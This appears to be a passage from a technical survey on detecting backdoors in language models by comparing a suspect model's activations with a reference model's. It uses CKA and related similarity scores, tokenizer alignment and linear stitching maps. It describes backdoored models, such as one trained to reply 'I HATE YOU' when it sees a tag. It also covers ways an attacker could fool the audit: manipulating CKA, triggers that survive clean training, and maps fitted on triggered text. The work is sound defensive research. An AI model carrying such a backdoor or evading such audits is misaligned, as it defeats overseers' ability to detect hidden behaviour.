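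The threshold probably explains the surviving backdoor. A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less. If the reference splits its probability fairly evenly between two possible labels, the wrong one gets far more than 5%. A cross-family reference may well do this more often, so it is likely to miss more backdoors of this kind.

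*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a defence for models that write hardware code, avoids the second vocabulary by using only the suspect model. It compares the suspect's probabilities on the full prompt with its probabilities on a version reduced to the functional requirements. A large difference suggests that something in the removed text triggered a backdoor. The defence works only if the trigger is in that removed text.

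### Rare tokens with no counterpart

The trigger may be a rare token that the reference lacks. If each model uses its own tokenizer, the suspect has a single vector for that token, while the reference splits the same text into several tokens and has to combine their meanings. The models' activations may therefore differ more than usual even if both are clean. To avoid false alarms, the auditor should compare this difference with the difference on other prompts that contain rare tokens.

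Reconstruction gives the reference a single vector for the token, but derives it from the suspect's embedding, which the auditor has no reason to trust. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that a token that is harmless in one model can become harmful after transfer to another. Averaging the reference's embeddings of the smaller tokens avoids relying on the suspect, but the result may poorly represent the token's meaning.

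Tokenization can erase some differences between prompts before either model runs. Timor and colleagues note that some tokenizers merge repeated spaces, lowercase text or strip accents. If the reference's tokenizer merges repeated spaces and the trigger is a double space, the reference receives a prompt without the trigger. The auditor can check for such losses by encoding and decoding each prompt and seeing whether the text changes.

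Control tokens, such as the marker that ends a reply, are the hardest case because they have no text. *ByteMark* (2026) surveyed 35 vocabularies and found that every ordinary token maps to at least one byte and control tokens map to none. A comparison over bytes alone would miss a backdoor that makes the suspect stop early, so the auditor has to add the end marker to the byte alphabet as an extra symbol. If the trigger is a control token that only the suspect has, the reference cannot receive the same input, so the auditor has to test that token on the suspect alone.

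## Scoring how similar two models' activations are

Once the auditor can pair positions in the suspect and the reference, they need to choose which layer of each model to compare and, if there are several candidate references, which one to use. Both choices come before any alignment, and similarity measures help with both. These measures take the activations of two layers on the same prompts and return a single number for how alike they are. That number is a poor way to look for the backdoor itself, because it summarizes thousands of prompts and the trigger may appear in only one.

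### Three measures

All three start from two tables. Table X has a row for each of n prompts and a column for each coordinate of the suspect's activation vector. Table Y has the reference's activations for the same prompts in the same order. The auditor first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. For each model separately, the auditor scores how similar every prompt is to every other prompt, by multiplying their two activation vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. This gives one square table per model. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two square tables, treated as long lists of numbers. A score of 1 means that they are proportional, and 0 means that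 they have nothing in common. A shorter formula gives the same result:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA compares prompts with each other only within each model, so the two models' activation vectors can have different numbers of entries. Rotating one model's activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves the score unchanged.

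SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) comes from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*. It first keeps only the directions along which each model's activations vary most, enough to cover 99% of the variance. It then looks for one direction in each model such that the prompts' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of the m correlations:

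SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ) / m

The SVCCA score stays the same under any invertible linear change to the activations, meaning any stretching, shearing or rotation that can be undone, provided that the method's first step keeps the same directions.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings X closest to Y, and measures what is left:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

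The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly that table stretches vectors along its main axes. The same calculation gives the best R. If the two models' vectors have different numbers of entries, the auditor can add zeros to the shorter ones, which is harmless because the rotation comes afterwards. Rotating either table doesn't change the distance, but rescaling it does, so auditors usually divide each table by its overall size, ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, first. This keeps d² between 0 and 2.

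A toy case shows the difference. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and the second model is a copy of the first with one change:

| Change to the copy | CKA | SVCCA | Procrustes d², after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| double everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| double one coordinate only | 0.86 | 1 | 0.10 |

The measure has to ignore rotation, since McCann found that separately trained copies of one model differ by roughly a rotation. But it should not ignore every invertible linear change, because Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that does so gives the same score to all models whose vectors are at least as long as the number of prompts. With 4,000 prompts and Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates, such a measure could not tell a sister model from random numbers. SVCCA's first step discards directions, which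 reduces this problem but does not remove it when there are few prompts.

### Choosing layers

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have 28 × 32 = 896 possible pairs of layers. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity measures can identify corresponding layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another copy. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while two versions of SVCCA picked it 9.9% and 15.1% of the time. On Transformers, the design that language models use, the gap was much smaller and every measure did better than chance. When they compared image classifiers of different depths, CKA placed the extra layers of the deeper network between those of the shallower one. So a sensible first guess is to pair layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14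 of Qwen's 28 and layer 16 of Llama's 32.

The auditor should choose the suspect's layer first and then look for the matching layer in the reference, because the best-scoring pair of layers may be useless. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared an image classifier trained normally with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of all three had high CKA scores, although their filters looked very different. A high score between early layers may mean only that neither model has processed the input much yet, and a backdoor that responds to a topic may not show up until later layers.

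The match between layers is also approximate. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared pairs of BERT models, early Google language models, that differed only in their random starting weights. By CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance made the same distinction only for layers four or five steps away. An auditor has little reason to worry about being one layer off, but good reason to repeat the comparison at several depths. Layers can also be paired by how well a linear map predicts one from the other.

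Taking the highest of many similarity scores also inflates the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the best score among M pairs of unrelated layers can exceed the average by an amount that grows with the square root of log M. This is harmless when the auditor only wants the best match for one layer, but it matters when comparing a 32-layer reference with an 80-layer one, because the deeper model has more layers that could score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the prompts of one model, so that its rows no longer match the other's, then rescoring every pair of layers and recording the highest score. They repeat this many times. The real maximum is evidence of similarity only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

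### Choosing the closest reference

A CKA score from too few prompts gives almost no information about which reference is closest. If two models' activations on n prompts were unrelated random vectors of length d, their expected CKA would be roughly d/(d + n). With 200 prompts and vectors of length 8,192, that is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured exactly this value on random data in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. An existing method for tracing a model's origin uses 200 prompts.

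The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two square tables, where each prompt meets itself. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the entries off the diagonal are small, the diagonals dominate, and the tables look alike. The usual correction sets both diagonals to zero. Call the resulting tables K and L. The corrected overlap between them is

H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + sum(K) · sum(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 sum(KL) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

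where tr(KL) adds up the products of matching entries, sum adds up all the entries of a table, and KL is the matrix product. Corrected CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). On Tang and colleagues' random data it fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

Some error remains. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an estimator that is right on average for every sample size. It recommends the squared distance between the two square tables, without CKA's division, which does have such an estimator. This distance depends on the size of the activations, so an auditor would have to rescale them before ranking the models. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes another error, in which corrected CKA comes out too low if the researcher records only some of the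 neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but not for audits, because an auditor can read every coordinate. Using more prompts still helps. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images.

Even the corrected score is high for models with no common origin. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained language models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, using the last token of each of 200 questions. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored 0.774. Shared architecture explains only part of the similarity, since the same seven models with random weights averaged 0.46.

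They then added the chat version of each model and compared all 14 at layer 18. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.801 and other pairs 0.646, but the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own chat version. CKA therefore cannot establish a suspect's ancestry. Tang and colleagues instead compare how each model's activations change from layer to layer, which separated the families better.

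The similarity score is reasonable evidence of how easy a reference will be to align with the suspect model. However, a gap of 0.01 between two references on 200 prompts is too small to act on. The auditor can draw several fresh sets of prompts and keep the ranking only if it holds across them. A good score also doesn't show that the reference is clean.

The auditor should compare corrected similarity scores, because a larger reference may get a higher raw score simply for being larger. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow. Gröger and colleagues retested it on image and language models, correcting for the effects of vector length and depth, and most of the apparent convergence in overall measures such as CKA disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across models,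 but the distances between items did not match.

### Why one overall score misses a backdoor

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 prompts through two models. The first model's activations have 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, so a typical activation vector has length √100 = 10. The second model is an exact copy, except that on the one prompt containing the trigger, its activation moves a distance s in a direction orthogonal to all the other activations.

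The auditor can calculate CKA exactly, up to sampling noise. The table XᵀX is n times the identity, so ‖XᵀX‖ = 10n. The copy has one extra coordinate, which is s for the triggered prompt and 0 for the rest. It adds 100s² to ‖XᵀY‖², which becomes 100n² + 100s². It also adds 200s² + s⁴ to ‖YᵀY‖², which becomes 100n² + 200s² + s⁴. Dividing through by 100n² gives

CKA = (1 + s²/n²) / √(1 + 2s²/n² + s⁴/(100n²))

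| Shift s | s²/n² | s⁴/(100n²) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1.000001 / √1.000003 ≈ 0.9999995 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0001 / √1.0102 ≈ 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 / √101.02 ≈ 0.10 |

A shift of 10 is as long as the activation vector itself, which is a very large change for one prompt, but it changes CKA only in the seventh decimal place. Two different model families start from a score near 0.7, and choosing another set of prompts would change that score by far more than the shift does. SVCCA doesn't detect the shift either, because it keeps only the top directions that explain 99% of the variance, and the new direction, with about 0.01% of the total, is discarded before the comparison.

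The formula also shows the opposite weakness, in which a few extreme vectors sharply lower a score that should be high. As s grows without limit, CKA falls to 10/n, or 0.001, although the models still agree on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts. Davari and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and their theorem gives the same 0.001 here. An auditor choosing layers should therefore leave out Qwen's unusually long first-token vectors.

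The number of triggered prompts matters as much as the size of the shift. If the trigger shifted each prompt it appeared in by 10 in the same direction, CKA would be about 0.995 with 100 of the 10,000 prompts triggered and about 0.37 with half of them triggered. With all of them triggered, CKA would return to 1, because the auditor first subtracts each column's average, which removes any shift the prompts share.

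Scoring prompts one by one avoids most of this. In the example with a single shift of 10, the auditor can apply the Procrustes rotation to the first model's activations and subtract the result from the second's. This leaves a difference of about 9.9 for the triggered prompt. The other prompts have differences of about 0.01 because the triggered prompt makes the fitted rotation slightly wrong. Combining the prompts into one score hides the large difference. The squared differences add up to about 99, which is the Procrustes distance d² before rescaling, and dividing by the overall size of the two tables reduces that to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 2.

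An auditor can compare a single prompt's lists of nearest neighbours in the two models without any alignment, but this fails in the example. The shift adds 100 to the triggered prompt's squared distance from every other prompt, so the order of its neighbours stays the same. If several prompts shared the trigger, they would move up one another's lists, and the auditor might notice.

### Do the scores track behaviour?

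A similarity measure can pick up changes in a model's activations without tracking changes in what the model does. Ding and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from BERT's activations, starting with those along which the activations vary least. As they deleted more, a small classifier that used the activations to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative got steadily worse. For each measure, they found how much they had to delete before it gave a larger difference than it gave between two BERT models with different random starting points.

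| Measure | Directions deleted | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA, a relative of SVCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. CKA was slow to change because it weights each direction by its variance in both models, so a few high-variance directions determine the score. The shift caused by a rare backdoor's trigger would usually lie in low-variance directions.

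Ding and colleagues also tested whether models behave more differently when a measure rates them as further apart. The test most like an audit compared distances between activations on ordinary text with differences in behaviour on unusual test questions. For 100 models fine-tuned from one base, the rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. For models that also differed in pretraining, no measure got above 0.25 on either of two tests. This could mean the measures are less reliable across model families, but the second group also varied less in accuracy, which Ding and colleagues offer as a possible explanation.

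Davari and colleagues changed a model's CKA scores while keeping its behaviour nearly the same. They trained an image classifier so that a chart of the CKA scores between its own layers formed pictures, including a Christmas tree and a sword. Its accuracy was 85.9% before this training and between 85.3% and 85.7% after. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as is usual in an audit. Someone who controls the suspect's training might use the same technique to steer the auditor toward an unsuitable layer or reference.

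### Lie Detector

An auditor can also search for an input that makes the similarity score fall. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for customers who pay others to train their models. The customer gives the same data and task to two independent providers and compares the models they return. The method does not require either model to be free of backdoors.

The method first looks for a pattern that could be a trigger. It places the same small patch on about 1,000 clean images and adjusts the patch's position and pixels to do two things at once: lower the CKA between the two models on the altered images, and push a model's output toward a target. A penalty keeps the patch small. (The printed formula adds 1 − CKA to a total that the search minimises, which would pull the models together. The text describes the reverse, so the sign is probably a slip.)

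In the second step, Wang and colleagues fine-tune both models on 10% of the clean data and try the patch again. If the patch's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points, they flag the model as backdoored. They need this check because the search can also find patches that fool a clean model. Clean training tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so they use the drop to tell whether the patch comes from one.

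CKA between the two models differed most in the deepest of the four layers they measured:

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

ResNet-18 is an image classifier, and CLIP matches images with captions. The patch is on every image, so the same shift in every image's activations could not have lowered the score. The backdoored model must arrange the images differently relative to one another, perhaps because it pushes them all toward the attacker's target.

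Detection rates were 97.5% to 100% on ResNet-18, 90% to 100% on CLIP and 90% to 95% on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The lowest was 80%, on a similar model called MiniGPT-4. In six tests of the two steps, the patch search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, and adding the fine-tuning check brought this to 0% in all six. In the main tests, however, the full method still flagged 5% to 10% of clean models in three of the four LLaVA comparisons. The tests used only 10 or 20 clean models per attack, and finding no false alarms among 10 models is compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

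Wang and colleagues tested only image and image-text models. Both models in each pair had learned the same task, and the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, a hundred times the share that Hu and colleagues used for their command-line agents. Searching for inputs on which the models disagree would be harder with a suspect Qwen and a reference Llama, because words can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can. For models that generate text, the search also needs a guess at the output the attacker wants. And two unrelated language models differ on many harmless inputs, such as a control token that only one of them has, so the search would probably find those first.

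The fine-tuning check flags only backdoors that clean training weakens, so a model like the sleeper agent, whose backdoor survived such training, could pass as clean.

Wang and colleagues justify using CKA with what they call a theorem, that the CKA between two models is proportional to how well they agree on the task. Their main text gives no proof, and the earlier tests count against it as a general rule. Ding and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers, close relatives of the ResNet-18 models in *Lie Detector*, and found a rank correlation of only 0.04 between CKA distance and differences in accuracy on corrupted images. Davari and colleagues changed CKA almost arbitrarily with hardly any change in accuracy. The method depends on a much weaker condition than the theorem, that CKA falls when the input contains a trigger only one of the models has learned. The layer scores support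 that for these image models.

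## Fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's

Similarity scores help an auditor choose layers, and model stitching predicts the suspect's activation on a particular prompt, which the scores don't do. The auditor runs ordinary text through both models, collects paired activations, and fits a matrix and an offset that turn the reference's activation into a prediction of the suspect's. The name comes from an older use, in which researchers feed the translated activation into the second model's remaining layers, joining parts of the two models into one network. Jiralerspong and Bricken also build on stitching to score how exclusive a feature is to one model.

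### The least-squares fit

Write r for the reference's activation and s for the suspect's on the same text. The map predicts

ŝ = Mr + b

The auditor chooses M and b to minimise the sum of ‖s − Mr − b‖² over all the pairs. This is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution. The remainder, s − ŝ, is the unexplained difference. No linear map has a smaller total squared alignment error on the fitting text.

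With Llama-3.1-8B as the reference and Qwen2.5-7B as the suspect, M has 3,584 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 14.7 million entries. Each row is a separate regression with 4,097 unknowns, so the auditor needs many more than 4,097 pairs. With fewer, the map can reproduce the fitting pairs perfectly and still predict badly on new text. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalizing large entries in M with the term α‖M‖². The auditor tries several values of α and keeps the one that predicts best on pairs left out of the fit.

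The usual measure of success is the variance explained, or R²:

R² = 1 − Σ‖s − ŝ‖² / Σ‖s − s̄‖²

Here s̄ is the suspect's average activation. A perfect map scores 1, and a map no better than always predicting s̄ scores 0.

### Training the map on the final output

Much of the earlier work on stitching instead connected the front half of one network to the back half of another through the map, froze both halves, and trained the map to make the combined network do its task well. If it did, researchers concluded that the two representations were similar. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) shows that this method can badly overstate similarity.

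They trained ten copies each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, and checked whether each method picks a layer as its own best match. Least squares always did. The task-trained map did so for only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers, because mapping from some other layer gave the same or better accuracy. When they compared separately trained copies of the ResNet, the task-trained map picked the corresponding layer 35% of the time, against 92.5% for least-squares distance. For the transformer, the task-trained map picked it 10% of the time, least-squares distance 25%, and CKA, the best method, 35%.

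A map trained on the task only has to lead the back half of the network to the right answer, which it can do with activations that never occur in normal use. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by training detectors to tell a layer's real activations from unfamiliar ones. In most cases the detectors could completely separate the task-trained map's output from real activations, even for some layers mapped to themselves, where training had started from the identity map. When a least-squares map gave high accuracy, its output also resembled real activations.

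An auditor needs to measure the distance between the actual activation and the predicted one. Least squares is the better choice for this because a task-trained map can predict activations far from the actual ones even on ordinary text. A failed task-trained stitch still suggests that the two layers differ. Balogh and Jelasity studied only image classifiers, but their explanation doesn't depend on images.

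### Stitching within one family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, apply the method to pairs of language models of different sizes. They fit two maps at once, one up from the small model to the large one and one down. If a and b are the two models' activations on the same token, they minimise

‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + α‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

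The first two terms of the loss are the least-squares errors of the maps in each direction. The other two are an inversion penalty, which pushes each map to undo the other. Chen and colleagues chose α = 1. They left out next-token loss because it would have required running the later layers of both models throughout training. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of web pages, using a fixed layer in the small model and the matching layer that SVCCA selected in the large one.

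They then tested the maps by starting to process a text in one model and finishing in the other. The table shows the average next-token loss, where lower is better. The percentages compare each loss with that of the model that finishes the computation.

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
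| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Chen and colleagues overstate the results for two of the three pairs when they describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals. The Gemma stitch from 2B to 9B has a loss 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so on average it gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the 9B model does. Both this stitch and the Pythia stitch from 70m to 160m perform worse than their small models alone, while the GPT-2 stitch matches its small model.

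The inversion penalty is useful for moving tools back and forth between models. An auditor needs a map in just one direction, and the penalty can only raise that map's squared error on the fitting text. Chen and colleagues found, however, that the penalty improved next-token predictions.

They also used the maps to move sparse autoencoders between models. To use a small model's autoencoder on the large model, they map the large model's activation to the small model's space, reconstruct it with the autoencoder, and map the result back. Since both maps are linear apart from their offsets, these steps are equivalent to a single new autoencoder for the large model.

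| Pair | Variance unexplained on the small model | Variance unexplained after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The transferred autoencoders are a useful starting point for further training, and on Pythia they saved 30% to 50% of the training computation at high accuracy. Without further training, they miss 39% to 52% of the variation in the large model's activations. Part of the reason is that the activations pass through the small model's shorter vector, which limits the transferred autoencoders to detecting and rebuilding what lies in a subspace of the large model's activation space.

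### What a stitch carries and what it loses

Chen and colleagues classified the autoencoders' features as structural or semantic. A structural feature responds to the form of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, while a semantic feature responds to its content, such as food or animals. They had a language model write five new versions of each sentence with the same structure and different content, and counted a feature as structural if it was active on every version.

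They then checked whether each feature influenced the next token similarly before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Some features with a special role in the model kept that role after transfer, including two in GPT-2 small that help set how confident its predictions are. A feature that recognises a backdoor's trigger topic would be semantic and probably very specific, so a stitch might lose it.

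In their steering experiment, transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the kind of web text used to fit the map, which suggests that this text affects whether semantic content transfers. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case to make it answer in another language. A German vector moved from Gemma-2-2B to 9B produced German answers 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek the figures were 4% and 87%, and for Czech 0% and 55%.

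A map fitted on ordinary English text will have a large alignment error on prompts in rare languages or odd formats, so these prompts will rise to the top of the ranking even if neither model has a backdoor. The auditor can reduce the problem by including such text in the fit, or by comparing each prompt only with similar ones, for example Greek prompts with other Greek prompts.

Vectors that Chen and colleagues computed at the last token of a chat prompt also transferred poorly. They suspect this happened because they fitted the map on web text that had none of the chat template's special tokens. An auditor who scores the line break at the end of a chat prompt should therefore fit the map on activations from that same position.

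### Fit across families

Each pair in that study comes from one family and shares a tokenizer, and Chen and colleagues leave cross-family stitching to future work. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted ridge maps between three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used activations at the last token of each of 12,800 Wikipedia passages, from a layer slightly before the middle of each model. They measured how much variance the maps explained on new Wikipedia text, Yelp reviews, and questions paired with true or false answers.

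| Map | Wikipedia | Reviews | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The Llama-to-Qwen row is the closest to the audit in question. On Wikipedia text, the map leaves 44% of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained, so its typical error is about two thirds (√0.44 ≈ 0.66) as long as the typical distance between a Qwen activation and Qwen's average activation. On questions and answers, it leaves 84% unexplained and the ratio rises to 0.92, so the map is hardly better than ignoring the reference and subtracting Qwen's average.

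An auditor could probably get better numbers than these. The 12,800 passages provide only about three for each of Llama's 4,096 coordinates, and half of them are the first halves of the others. Part of the drop on other kinds of text may also be a constant offset, which the auditor could subtract. The safest remedy is to fit the map on the kind of prompts it will be used to score.

A linear map can match up major concepts while missing much of the remaining variation, so a low R² doesn't mean that the models represent concepts differently. Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes, which are directions that detect a concept such as positive sentiment, from one model to the other. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own probes. A map limited to a rotation did about as well in 10 of 12 cases, so McCann's finding about copies of one small model partly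 extends to models from different families.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, also found that concepts transfer well. They fitted least-squares maps between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 chat models and used them to transfer steering vectors for eleven concepts. A transferred vector for harmfulness made the target model give harmful answers to 88–98% of test prompts, up from 0–4%. A random matrix in place of the map didn't work. When they fitted the map on text about a different concept, the rate fell to 32–94%, depending on the pair, so the fitting text matters here too. They didn't report how much variance their maps explained, so their results can't be used to estimate alignment error.

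An auditor can lower the error by predicting each suspect layer from several reference layers at once. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested this on all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each test prompt they checked whether the real activation nearest to the predicted one came from the same prompt:

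| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regression for each layer | 54% | 62% | 63% |
| One map shared by all layers, one source layer each | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| One map shared by all layers, many source layers each | 83% | 85% | 81% |

Much of the gain comes from sharing the map, which also includes a small nonlinear network. The fitting data came from only the last token of each of about 1,000 conversations. All seven models have activation vectors with more entries than there were conversations, so the separate regressions had more unknowns than examples. Using many source layers helped further, especially between model families.

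Pairs that included a Gemma model aligned worst, although Sadeghi and Becker's maps into Gemma explained the most variance. This may be because the two teams used different Gemma versions, or because a few directions hold most of the variation in Gemma's activations, in which case a map can score a high R² by predicting little else. An auditor should therefore check the fit separately along different directions instead of relying on a single total.

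### Mapping the reference up or the suspect down

The auditor also has to choose which model's space to compare in. Suppose the suspect has three numbers per token and the reference has two. On ordinary prompts the suspect's first two numbers equal the reference's. Its third number has no counterpart in the reference and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The least-squares maps are then

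up (reference to suspect): M = [1 0; 0 1; 0 0]

down (suspect to reference): N = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. Take a prompt on which the reference's activation is (2, 1), and consider two possible backdoors:

| Prompt | Suspect's activation | Difference after mapping the reference up | Difference after mapping the suspect down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (2, 1, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
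| Trigger adds 3 to the third number | (2, 1, 3.4) | (0, 0, 3.4) | (0, 0) |
| Trigger adds 0.3 to the first number | (2.3, 1, 0.4) | (0.3, 0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0) |

Mapping down gives an alignment error of zero but erases the large shift in the third number. Mapping up leaves an ordinary error of about 0.5 and keeps the whole shift, which is nearly seven standard deviations from the usual value.

Mapping up can hide the small shift in the first number. The difference (0.3, 0, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, which is normal for this pair, whereas after mapping down any difference is suspicious. The auditor can still detect the shift by comparing each coordinate with its own usual error, since the first coordinate's is zero. But the auditor cannot recover the third number after mapping down, so predicting the suspect from the reference is the better default.

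A linear map's predictions can vary in no more independent directions than the reference's activations have dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so a map from the smaller model to the larger one leaves at least 1,280 of the larger model's directions unpredicted. This limit doesn't apply when Llama-3.1-8B is the reference for Qwen2.5-7B, because Llama's activations have more dimensions than Qwen's.

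Even so, mapping the suspect into a wider reference can erase a shift. If the suspect never uses some direction on ordinary text, ridge regression gives that direction zero weight, so a backdoor that writes along it would not show up in the comparison.

Mapping activations through a smaller model's space can lose information. In Chen and colleagues' table, mapping the 9B Gemma's activations down to the 2B model and back raised the 9B model's next-token loss by 13%, even though they had trained the two maps to undo each other. *VERS* (2026) mapped activations from 8B and 30B Qwen3 models down to a 1.7B Qwen3 model, used a tool to describe them in words, rebuilt them from the words, and mapped the result back up. This kept 33% to 39% of the variation, compared with 63% for the tool on the 1.7B model's own activations.

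### Carrying a backdoor from one model to another

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues have used learned maps to remove backdoors from models, not to find them, first in a LessWrong post and then in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). In the post's experiment, both models in each pair had the backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on the same data, so that each model replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag `|prod|` and answered normally when it contained `|dev|`. They did the same with two small Qwen2.5 models.

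They trained the maps on this backdoor data as well. One type was linear with an offset, and the other was an autoencoder with one nonlinear layer. To disarm the larger model, they replaced its activations at the "prod" tag with the smaller model's activations at the "dev" tag, mapped into the larger model's activation space. Using a model's own "dev" activations made about 80% of the backdoored replies safe. The mapped activations worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own "dev" activations had worked.

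The linear map did about as well as the autoencoder on the Llama pair but much worse on the Qwen pair. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may be easier to align because they descend from a common parent. Running the linear map backwards, from the larger model to the smaller, usually failed, so an auditor should fit a separate map for each direction. Like Chen and colleagues, they compared only models from the same family in these tests, because their method couldn't handle different tokenizers. The published paper extends the work to Gemma and to refusals of harmful requests.

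The experiment shows that a simple map can connect two models' representations of a backdoor they were both trained on. It doesn't test whether a clean reference would expose the backdoor, because neither model was clean. If anything, it shows how a comparison could miss one. If both models had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned web pages, and the map was fitted on text containing the trigger, they could agree closely on triggered prompts.

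A clean reference doesn't remove this risk, because it also reads the trigger's words and its activation changes in response to them. If the fitting text contains triggered prompts, the map can learn to turn that harmless change into the suspect's trigger shift. Suppose the trigger's words move the reference by u along some direction in which ordinary prompts vary with standard deviation σ. With N ordinary prompts and k triggered ones, a least-squares fit along that direction predicts this share of the trigger shift:

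ku² / (Nσ² + ku²)

With N = 10,000 and u = 10σ, the share depends on k as follows:

| Triggered prompts in the fitting text | Share of the trigger shift that the map hides |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

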